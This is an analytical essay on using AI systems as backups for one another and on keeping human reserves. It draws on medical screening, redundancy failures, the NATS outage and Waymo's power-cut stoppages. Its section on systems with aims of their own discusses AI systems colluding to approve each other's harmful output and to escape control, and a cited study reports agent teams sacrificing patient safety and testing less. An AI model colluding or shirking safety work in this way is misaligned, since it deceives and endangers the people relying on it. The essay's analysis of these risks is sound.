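Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, is the quickest way to lose the benefit of humans making different errors from the AI. Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist reading alone would catch 70 of those. If she accepts the AI's result on half of the exams without checking it properly, she catches only 35, and the number both miss rises from 30 to 65.

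An audit of her accuracy might not reveal this. If she is right 85% of the time on her own and the AI is right 90% of the time, she can improve her score by copying the AI, even though she then stops being a backup. A service that wants to know whether its radiologists still work as a second channel has to measure how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when an AI was marking suspicious growths. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from software. But people do not always defer to software, and the radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected many of its warnings.

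But radiologists can reject a false alarm more easily than they can notice a cancer the software missed, because they tend to look closely at a marked area and only quickly at an exam with a low risk score. MASAI used this effect deliberately. Hernström and colleagues call it a "beneficial bias" because radiologists who know that an exam is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms. If the software gives a low score to a cancer it cannot recognise, however, the only radiologist who reads that exam expects to find nothing and is more likely to miss the cancer too.

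There is a faint hint of this in the results. AI-supported reading found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention an earlier study that did not find that these cancers get low scores.

People can also learn the AI's habits. A trainee who learns what matters from the software's marks may never learn to look anywhere else. In a letter responding to Budzyń and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees may fail to develop the search patterns of skilled doctors, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. Radiologists also influence AI systems when their labels are used as training data.

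### Deskilling in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared exams done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

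The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of exams (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of exams done without AI (145 of 648). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. If AI caused the drop, using it part of the time for three months lowered these experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth.

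There are good reasons for doubt, and the researchers list most of them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of exams rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. The detection rate in exams with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the rate before AI arrived. A change in patients or workload would explain both lower rates more simply than Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that the AI made up for only part of the lost skill.

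The fall was also uneven. Five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Centres with the highest initial rates fell most, which would also happen if luck had inflated those rates. The average number of advanced adenomas per exam did not change. In their reply to the letters, the researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

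Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran a more careful test in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 exams in three phases, and the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
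| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The inexperienced doctors' higher final figure mostly reflects differences between patients, so they apparently did not learn anything lasting from the AI. But the AI had not helped the experienced doctors, and if they largely ignored it, they had little reason to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors did their unaided exams while still using AI on other days, so any loss might be temporary.

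*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the same study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths. That is possible, but it seems unlikely that doctors with AI overlooked half of all cancers, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

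Together, these studies do not establish that using AI part of the time erodes an expert's skill. But they test a much milder change than the one proposed. Every doctor in them kept doing colonoscopies by hand, and many exams in Poland and Japan took place without AI. A radiologist whose employer uses three AI systems to read scans instead would get no practice at reading them.

In another of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that moving attention from one task to another is harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills they would need if the AI failed or misled them. They recommend separately measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI off. This advice is sensible, but the proposal is meant to avoid that work.

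### When no person could do the job

For some functions, defenders of an AI-only backup are right that there is no human channel to keep. A bank's fraud software approves or declines a card payment while the customer waits. No human team could check millions of payments a day at that speed, however well it practised. Where people never did the job in this form, the choice of backup is between a second AI and a reduced service.

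Ability can create the same problem as speed. By Steyvers and colleagues' formula, a person who is right 90% of the time adds almost nothing to an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, even if a program weighs their answers perfectly. In practice, she would probably make the results worse by overruling the AI. As AI improves, more tasks will reach this point, possibly including radiology.

But this argument assumes that the AI stays at 99.9%. If an unnoticed fault lowers its accuracy to 85%, the same person becomes more accurate than the AI. The argument is also weaker for jobs that people did well until recently, since some of the gap between them and the AI may come from their loss of practice. And people who cannot match the AI on each decision can still help in other ways. The bank's staff could hold large payments for a day and investigate them, or notice from customers' complaints that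 the software has started declining honest people.

### Checking every output or standing in reserve

How well a person works as a backup also depends on whether her job is to catch the AI's errors or take over from it. A checker reviews the AI's outputs every day, whereas a reserve works unaided when the AI is unavailable, much as nuclear plant operators can use manual controls.

A human checker's errors have to differ from the AI's. Her main weakness is automation bias, so she should record her own reading before she sees the AI's. It hardly matters whether human reserves make the same errors as the AI, since they work when it is switched off, but there must be enough of them who can still do the job. Their main weakness is deskilling. Checkers may not be able to serve as reserves, because someone who has spent five years approving an AI's readings may be unable to produce her own.

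Some arrangements support both roles. In a service run like the AI arm of MASAI, a person would already be reading every exam, and losing the software would increase radiologists' reading to only about 1.8 times its usual amount. A service that has automated most of its reading could instead have radiologists read a random tenth of exams without AI. If it screens 100,000 women a year, that sample would be 10,000 exams and, at MASAI's detection rates, would contain around 50 to 60 detectable cancers. That is enough to show within a year that the AI has started missing half of such cancers, but too few to show that it is missing an additional one in twenty.

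The sample of 10,000 unaided readings would maintain a much smaller reserve of radiologists than double reading would. Most of MASAI's radiologists read more than 5,000 exams a year. At 5,000 each, the sample would keep two radiologists in practice, while double reading for all 100,000 women would need 40.

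## How adding systems can make the whole less reliable

A backup can cause failures that would not have happened without it. The best-known account of this is Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan, a political scientist, warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. Extra components can introduce new ways for several components to fail from the same cause, people who feel protected may take more risks, and guards who know there are others may each do less.

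### Extra parts that can disable the rest

An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it is also one more engine that can explode. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines a plane that needs only one working engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. If q is the chance that an engine fails and c is the share of failures that are explosions, the chance of losing a plane with n engines is

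1 − (1 − cq)ⁿ + ((1 − c)q)ⁿ

The last term is the chance that every engine stops without exploding, and the rest is the chance of at least one explosion.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without exploding | Plane lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | less than 0.1% | 3.9% |

In this example, two engines are safest. The beta-factor model cannot show this because its common-cause term stays the same however many systems there are, whereas here that danger grows with every engine. Boeing used far more realistic figures and reached the same conclusion about its 777, which has two engines.

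An AI system that reads scans usually needs a connection to the hospital's image archive. Each new system therefore gives attackers another way in and adds a supplier whose faulty update could crash computers that the other systems use. If each system has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker shut down the whole network, the chance with three systems is almost 3%. Running each system on separate machines, with read-only copies of the scans, would remove much of this risk.

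Systems can also fail together because the same people maintain them. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Similarly, a contractor who connects three AI systems to a scanner could give all three the same wrong setting.

### Feeling protected

Sagan's main example of people taking more risks is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his account. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from working. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer supported a delay, then changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. But the cold made both seals less resilient.

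Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to an engineering culture that had come to accept known risks. Sagan's explanation is compatible with these, since a manager under pressure has more reason to welcome news of a backup.

The proposal to let human skills lapse is an example of taking more risk because a backup exists. In the earlier example, a radiologist reading alone would catch 70 of the 100 cancers that an AI misses. Suppose a second AI would catch 40 of them. Adding the second AI can help if the radiologist stays, but if the service dismisses the radiologist because it now has two AIs, missed cancers double from 30 to 60.

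### Leaving it to the others

The third problem, which Sagan calls social shirking, is that people do less when they believe someone else will do the job. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers.

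Sagan illustrated the effect with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data supported this assumption and that others give very different results. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards succeed or fail independently:

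| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs them 15% of their effectiveness | Each costs them 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn is right that a total collapse at six guards is implausible, since many sites employ more than six. He adds that a larger force can require two people to be present for any dangerous task, and recommends mock attacks to measure how guards perform.

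Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's problems. Extra guards improved security at first but then reduced it, because the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed and infiltrators got in. Shirking made the decline worse. Taking more risks did not cause the decline by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results depend on the assumption that supervision capacity stays fixed, which seems realistic for AI too, since a hospital with enough staff to test one system properly may do a poor job of testing three.

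### Teams of AI agents

AI agents may shirk because they are often told that they have colleagues. Engineers did not have to worry about this with machines because, as Sagan points out, mechanical parts are unaware of one another.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The teams gave up more safety to save money than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the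 single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models tested, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The model that read the transcripts had access to each program's final score, which may have influenced its judgements, so the behaviours may explain less of the gap than these figures suggest.

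The effect also varied by task. For a program that recommends news articles, the gap ranged from 3 points for Mythos Preview to 17 points, and the three behaviours explained it less well. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it.

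These results apply only partly to backups. Each programmer in the teams had one piece of the job, whereas a backup that reads mammograms does the whole job itself. It does not need to communicate with the first system, or even be told that it exists. A service can therefore prevent this kind of shirking by giving each system only the scan. It cannot do so if the second system has to check the first one's answer, or if several agents work together to repair a faulty system. Developers and hospital staff also know that there are two systems, and they may each assume that the other system will catch a problem. Making one person responsible for the combined result is a sensible precaution.

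### Settling disagreements

When AI systems disagree, something has to choose between their answers. Suppose three systems fail together once in 100,000 cases, but the program that compares their answers fails once in 10,000. The whole arrangement then fails about once in 10,000 cases at best.

Downer explains that engineers cannot solve this by duplicating the chooser, because two choosers can also disagree and would then need another chooser, and so on. Having a person choose does not remove the problem either. In 1989, one engine of a British airliner failed near Kegworth in England, and the pilots shut down the working one.

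A component that chooses between systems must also be able to detect when one has failed. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards because a sensor had failed. The sensor had a backup, but the designers had assumed a failed sensor would produce zero volts, and this one produced a high voltage.

Two faulty systems are even harder to recognise when they agree. BEA's *Information Sheet I*, from France's air accident investigators, describes an Airbus A320 that crashed into the sea in 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew lost control while checking the system meant to prevent a stall. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, ice had blocked two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air, which disabled the protection. Code7700, an aviation website, quotes their stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. As the plane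 slowed and its true angle rose, any rule that relied on the two closest readings would have rejected the only working sensor.

The same thing can happen in screening. Suppose a service screens 150,000 women, of whom 1,000 have cancer. Systems A, B and C each miss 100 cancers. A and B learned from radiologists' labels, so they tend to miss the same ones, while C learned from biopsies:

| Systems that miss the cancer | Number of cancers |
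|---|---|
| None | 790 |
| Only A | 30 |
| Only B | 30 |
| Only C | 70 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 10 |

Each system also wrongly flags 3% of healthy women. If these false alarms are independent, the service can choose between these results:

| Whom the service recalls | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by A, used alone | 100 | 4,470 |
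| Women flagged by at least two systems | 80 | about 390 |
| Women flagged by any system | 10 | about 13,000 |
| Women flagged by all three systems | 210 | 4 |

The majority vote misses 80 cancers. In 70 of these cases, only one system had flagged the cancer, and in 50 of the 70 that system was C. The service bought C because it differs from A and B, but when C alone flags a cancer, A and B outvote it.

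Yet outvoting a lone warning is right more than 99% of the time, because the 70 correct warnings are mixed in with about 12,600 false alarms that also came from a single system. Finding the 70 cancers would mean rereading about 12,700 exams, more than a year's work for two radiologists who each read 5,000 exams a year.

The best voting rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how much the systems' errors overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models to show that shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require.

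Letting the systems discuss their answers first does not remove the problem. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), He, Qiao and colleagues had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. Afterward, the models were split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the outvoted model was right in about a quarter of those splits. Having another language model read the debate and pick the winner gave worse results than the majority vote. *SLMJury* (2026) also found that debate can lead a model with the right answer to adopt another model's confident mistake.

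He and colleagues had more success with a small statistical program that used information about how the models had argued, such as whether the outvoted model kept its position and offered new evidence. When the program overturned a vote, it was right 81% of the time. But the researchers tuned it on questions with known answers, and they would need similar data to use it for any new task.

When AI systems disagree, deciding what to do is much easier if one option is clearly safer. A bank can hold a large payment for a few hours if its fraud systems disagree about it. A doctor with an urgent patient may have no safer option, because giving a drug and withholding it could both be fatal.

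### Systems with aims of their own

All these failures are accidental. If AI systems had aims that conflicted with their users', they might also fail together on purpose, which is called collusion. For example, two systems that are supposed to check each other's work could each approve the other's harmful output. Past errors would be a poor guide to this risk, because colluding systems could behave well until they had something to gain.

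Some researchers assume that very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that they would not. He restated the argument in 2022, and it also appears in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It has four premises:

1. Collusion becomes harder as more systems have to take part and as their knowledge, abilities and roles differ more. A system that designs a machine and one trained to find faults in the design have less reason to cooperate than two copies of the designer.
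2. People can arrange the work so that deception fails unless every system takes part. One honest critic is then enough to expose it.
3. Developers control the conditions. They can limit which systems exchange messages, withhold information about the wider situation, and use fixed models that do not remember earlier questions.
4. Most of these measures are good engineering anyway. Competing proposals and independent critics also improve ordinary answers, so safety need not cost much.

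Drexler concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

He claims only that such groups are possible, so an example of systems that collude would not prove him wrong. But a hospital needs to know that its own systems would not collude, and three commercial models meet few of his conditions. The group is small, the models learned from much of the same material, and under a majority vote two colluding models are enough to deceive the hospital.

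Suppose each of three systems has a 30% chance of being willing to join a deception. If these chances are independent, there is about a 22% chance that at least two would join, enough to win a majority vote, and a 2.7% chance that all three would, leaving no objection to investigate. Investigating every lone objection is therefore much safer than taking a majority vote. But if the systems are so similar that either all of them would join or none would, the deception has a 30% chance of succeeding under either rule.

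Critics also doubt that different aims would prevent collusion. Two systems with different aims might both benefit if people could not switch them off, and they could agree to share the gains. Only systems with exactly opposed aims would have nothing to gain from any deal, and critics doubt developers could reliably build such systems. Very capable systems might not need to exchange messages to collude if each could predict the other's reasoning. This would be easiest for copies of the same system, which Drexler accepts should often count as a single source.

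Defenders of diverse systems reply that a shared interest in escaping control does not guarantee a stable alliance. Some systems might share enough of people's aims to side with them, and a system that expected its partners to betray it later would have a reason to expose them now. How well either argument holds depends on how people use the systems. Drexler's is most convincing for systems that each answer a narrow question and keep no memory of it. It is weaker for agents that work together for days, because they need the messages, shared files and background knowledge that he would restrict.

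Research from 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether rival companies' models would secretly work together against their users. It shows that models can cooperate on tasks people give them and that people can combine models to do harm, but also that teams of agents often fail because they coordinate badly. Cooperation on an assigned task is weak evidence about whether models would collude in secret.

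An organisation can still take inexpensive precautions. It can stop its backup systems from exchanging messages, and it can have a practised specialist investigate serious objections from a single system, even when the others disagree.

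## What happens when every system fails at once

The last premise of the argument for letting human skills lapse is that joint failure is rare or mild enough to tolerate. How mild it is depends on what people can do afterwards. Someone has to notice the failure. Staff then have to make the situation safe, for example by grounding aircraft, and continue as much of the work as they can while engineers find the fault and restore normal service.

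Two recent failures show these stages in detail. One involved ordinary software and the other a single company's cars, so neither involved rival AI systems. But in both, one cause disabled automated channels at once, and the people in reserve could not keep up.

### One flight plan and two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans failed at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. The system extracts the UK part of each flight's route and passes it to controllers. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), it received a plan at 8:32 am for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed near Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The software searched for that code in the airline's original plan and found it, but there DVL meant Devil's Lake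 in North Dakota.

The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software detected the contradiction and shut down, as designed, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup computer took over, received the same plan and shut down too, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

The two computers had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which protected them against hardware failures. But they ran the same software, so the backup gave no protection against a software fault. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without losing both computers, but that record was weak evidence of how it would handle a plan unlike any of them.

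A different program would probably have kept working. In June 2024 NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have set the problem plan aside for a person to handle and continued with the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021. Both versions shared a fault that could make them confuse the two places, but only the newer one stopped because of it. This is good evidence that design diversity protects against outages. The 2018 version might still have needed changes, since the supplier had rewritten the program to handle new routes.

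### Carrying on by hand

NATS staff could type only about 60 flight plans an hour into the next system by hand, while the software handled around 800 an hour in a busy period. The control centre had seven terminals for this work because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected.

Controllers also had a four-hour store of processed plans. It began to go out of date immediately, as flights changed their speeds and routes, so staff spent most of their effort on updating the plans of aircraft already in the air. They also had to limit traffic well before the store ran out, because a plane that took off at 11 am might not reach UK airspace until the afternoon. NATS gives this sequence in its final report:

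| Time | Progress of the repair | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Both computers stop | No special limit |
| 8:59 am | An engineer on site tries restarting the software | No special limit |
| 11:00 am | A more specialised engineer is driving to the site | 360 |
| 12:30 pm | Attempts to restart the hardware have failed | 60 |
| 1:00 pm | The supplier has found a way to isolate the problem plan | 30 |
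| 2:27 pm | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |
| 6:03 pm | Staff lift the last restrictions | No special limit |

Engineers noticed the failure at once, but many airlines and airports learned of it more than two hours later. Some smaller airports heard about it from BBC News. Airlines told the review that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare.

The failure caused no reported safety incidents, so the manual backup did its most important job, but it did much less to keep people moving. NATS (2023) counted 5,592 flights in UK airspace that day, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 it had forecast. The review estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost £75 million to £100 million in total. A backup can therefore be large enough to keep everyone safe but far too small to maintain the service.

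The repair took almost six hours because the fault kept coming back. A separate message system held the problem plan in a queue and resent it whenever engineers reconnected the computers, which then shut down again. The engineers had paused new messages and believed nothing was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault. When they called the supplier, its staff worked out what to do in about 20 minutes.

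### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

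Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company's data, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, show 1,593 stoppages, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if all 70 assistants had been on duty at once, each would have had about 43 cars to look after.

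Such a ratio works if cars need help at different times. Suppose ten assistants can each answer one request a minute, and cars normally send eight a minute. If a power cut raises that to 20 a minute for half an hour, 300 requests pile up. Once demand returns to normal, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only two requests a minute, so clearing it takes another two and a half hours.

The city's emergency staff faced the same queue. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

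Stopping is usually safest when a single self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars stopping at busy junctions endanger people elsewhere in the city. Waymo eventually paused its service and had its cars pull over and park, but it delayed this so that passengers could finish their trips. An organisation that plans for joint failure therefore has to consider what happens if every machine enters its "safe" state at once.

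Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also means fewer human checks in unusual conditions. The company told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

Hiring more remote assistants would not help if the cars could not reach them. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, warned that losing all wireless communications would have cut the cars off from remote help entirely. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of an earthquake in which hundreds of frozen cars block rescuers. The human backup would then fail from the same cause as the cars it was supposed to help.

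In both cases, managers had sized the human reserve for problems that arrive a few at a time. When systems fail together, people get the whole workload at once. An organisation that assumes its AI systems fail independently will probably make the same mistake with whatever staff it keeps.

### When agreement looks like proof

Air traffic engineers knew within seconds that they had a problem. A joint silent failure, in which all the systems give wrong answers that look normal, may have no obvious beginning. It can even make a service look more reliable, because the systems agree with each other.

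Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that they are right when they often make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. But if both are wrong 6% of the time, about 6.5% of those answers are wrong, and a manager who assumes independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

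Some services might watch for trouble by counting how often their systems disagree. This catches a fault in one system but can miss a fault in both. Take two mammography systems that each miss 100 of every 1,000 cancers, with 60 missed by both. They disagree on 80 cancers. Now suppose the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and 200 of every 1,000 cancers become invisible to both systems. If they perform as before on the other 800, the figures change as follows:

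| Per 1,000 cancers | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems miss the cancer | 60 | 248 |
| The systems disagree | 80 | 64 |

The number of cancers that both systems miss has quadrupled, while disagreements have fallen by a fifth. Someone who saw only the disagreements might conclude the new machine was an improvement.

A second AI cannot reveal the fault here because the fault affects it too. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as women who develop symptoms or radiologists who regularly read a sample of scans without AI. In a service whose patients include 600 women with cancer each year, both systems would miss about 110 more cancers a year until someone collected that evidence and noticed the fault.

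Even then, switching the systems off and starting again would not correct the results they had already produced. Unlike an outage, which leaves work undone, a silent failure leaves wrong results mixed in with right ones. If the service had screened 100,000 women since the fault began, radiologists would have to reread all of those scans to find the missed cancers. At 5,000 exams a year each, 20 radiologists would need a year to do this, on top of reading new scans while the AI was out of use.

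The NATS software avoided this kind of harm by shutting down when its results made no sense. The shutdown was expensive, and the review concluded that the system should have isolated the one bad flight plan and kept running. But stopping was much better than showing controllers a false route. AI systems can sometimes do something similar, such as refusing scans from an unfamiliar machine. They cannot do it reliably when a wrong reading looks just like a right one, because the software has no contradiction to detect.

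### A rule for deciding whether to keep people

An organisation can compare the yearly cost of keeping practised staff with the losses those staff would prevent. It should keep a human reserve if

p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance of a joint failure in a given year, L is the loss it would cause with no human reserve, s is the share of that loss the reserve could prevent, and C is the yearly cost of keeping the reserve ready.

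Suppose a joint failure would cost $10 billion, people could avert 30% of that, and keeping them costs $5 million a year:

| Yearly chance of joint failure | Average loss averted per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 | Do not keep the reserve |
| 1 in 600 | $5 million | Break even |
| 1 in 100 | $30 million | Keep the reserve |

The first and last rows could describe the same two AI systems. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, they fail together once in 10,000 years if their failures are independent, and once in 100 years if they always fail together. So changing only the assumption about independence could reverse the organisation's decision.

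The reserve breaks even when the second system fails in one out of six cases in which the first does, so the systems do not need to be identical for it to be worthwhile. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, when one leading model was wrong, another company's model was also wrong about 48% of the time. That figure is for single answers, and the overlap between failures serious enough to cost billions could be much higher or lower.

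Direct observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the organisation would need about 2,800 years without a joint failure to show with 99% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 600 a year. It can instead average over the possibilities. If managers think there is an 80% chance that the systems are independent and a 20% chance that they always fail together, the average chance of joint failure is about 1 in 480 a year. The reserve would then avert about $6.2 million a year in losses, more than it costs, so being 80% sure that the systems are independent is not enough to justify letting the staff go.

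NATS told the review that about 200 extra staff could do 80% of the software's work during the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. If they could avert 80% of a £75 million to £100 million loss, they would pay for themselves with one such failure about every six or seven years. The software had run for almost five years when it failed, so on that record alone, employing the staff would have cost slightly less than going without them.

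The review nevertheless accepted NATS's case against hiring them, on both cost and safety grounds. NATS argued that so much typing would introduce more errors, and that airlines change more flight plans during disruption, which adds to the work. One failure is also weak evidence of how often to expect another, especially since engineers have fixed the fault. The decision seems reasonable, but closer on cost than the review suggests. NATS would have had to pay the staff, while airlines bore about £65 million of the loss, so a company following its own interests might keep too few staff in reserve.

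Treating the reserve as all or nothing is another easy way to misuse the rule. Suppose the chance of joint failure in the $10 billion example is 1 in 1,000. The full reserve averts $3 million a year and costs $5 million, so it is not worth keeping under the rule. But a core team costing $1 million might avert 20% of the loss by handling the most urgent cases, while the other $4 million averts only another 10%. The core team would then avert $2 million a year and be worth keeping.

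The share that people can avert also depends on whether they practise. If deskilling cuts it from 30% to 3%, joint failures would have to happen every 60 years, rather than every 600, to justify the same payroll. A reserve of people who have lost their skills will therefore look like a waste of money, and cutting their training further weakens the case for keeping them.

### Losses that nobody can undo

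The rule uses averages, which suit losses that an organisation can recover from. An airline, for example, can refund passengers and run its normal timetable the following week. But nobody can compensate a patient who has died, and the money a company saved in earlier years does not help it if a $10 billion loss then bankrupts it.

For losses like these, it makes more sense to set a limit on the chance of disaster and then spend whatever is necessary to stay below it. Small yearly chances also add up. Over 50 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 0.5%, and a yearly chance of 1 in 100 becomes about 39%. If an organisation cannot tell which it faces, it should plan for the higher one, because it cannot correct an underestimate after the disaster.

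Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost any expense, since nobody can rule out a disaster. It is most convincing where a failure could kill many people and a practised reserve could prevent much of the harm. It doesn't justify keeping staff who would be too slow or too few to make a difference.

Once the skill disappears, it can be hard to restore. According to the review, the last NATS staff who know how to maintain its old flight data systems will have retired by 2030. A hospital that let all its radiologists go would need years to train replacements and might have nobody to teach them, so keeping them in practice for another year leaves it able to change its mind.

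### Repairs that depend on the failed system

NATS engineers found that some of their repair tools depended on the equipment they were trying to repair. When an engineer entered the correct password, the server could not verify it because the password database was on the other server, which contributed to a 26-minute delay. The central monitoring tool could not control the flight plan computers while both were down, and nobody had tested it in those conditions. This did not slow the repair, because the engineers could access the computers another way.

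AI could make this dependence much deeper. Suppose a hospital's engineers rely on a language model to read error logs and write fixes, and that model also fails. If it goes down, they know they have to work without it. But if it keeps running with a fault nobody has noticed, it may give them a convincing but wrong explanation, and a second model with the same fault may give the same one.

Testing the repair can be circular too. If the hospital labelled its test scans using the AI's past readings, a system that still misses the same tumours will pass. The hospital needs scans labelled from biopsies or later diagnoses.

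Outside experts can only partly replace in-house skills. NATS's supplier could concentrate on one customer with one fault, but if a shared fault disabled AI systems in hundreds of hospitals, they would all call the same few engineers. Each hospital would need staff who could keep patients safe while it waited, and who had practised restarting the system without AI.

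## What nuclear and aviation practice require of a backup

Since the 1970s, engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have backed up safety-critical computers with different machines, people or both. Their choice has depended on how quickly someone would have to act and what would happen if nobody did.

### The US nuclear policy

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling when readings such as temperature and pressure leave their safe range. Plants have several copies of this system in case one breaks. When manufacturers began to replace analogue electronics with computers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried that one design fault could disable every copy.

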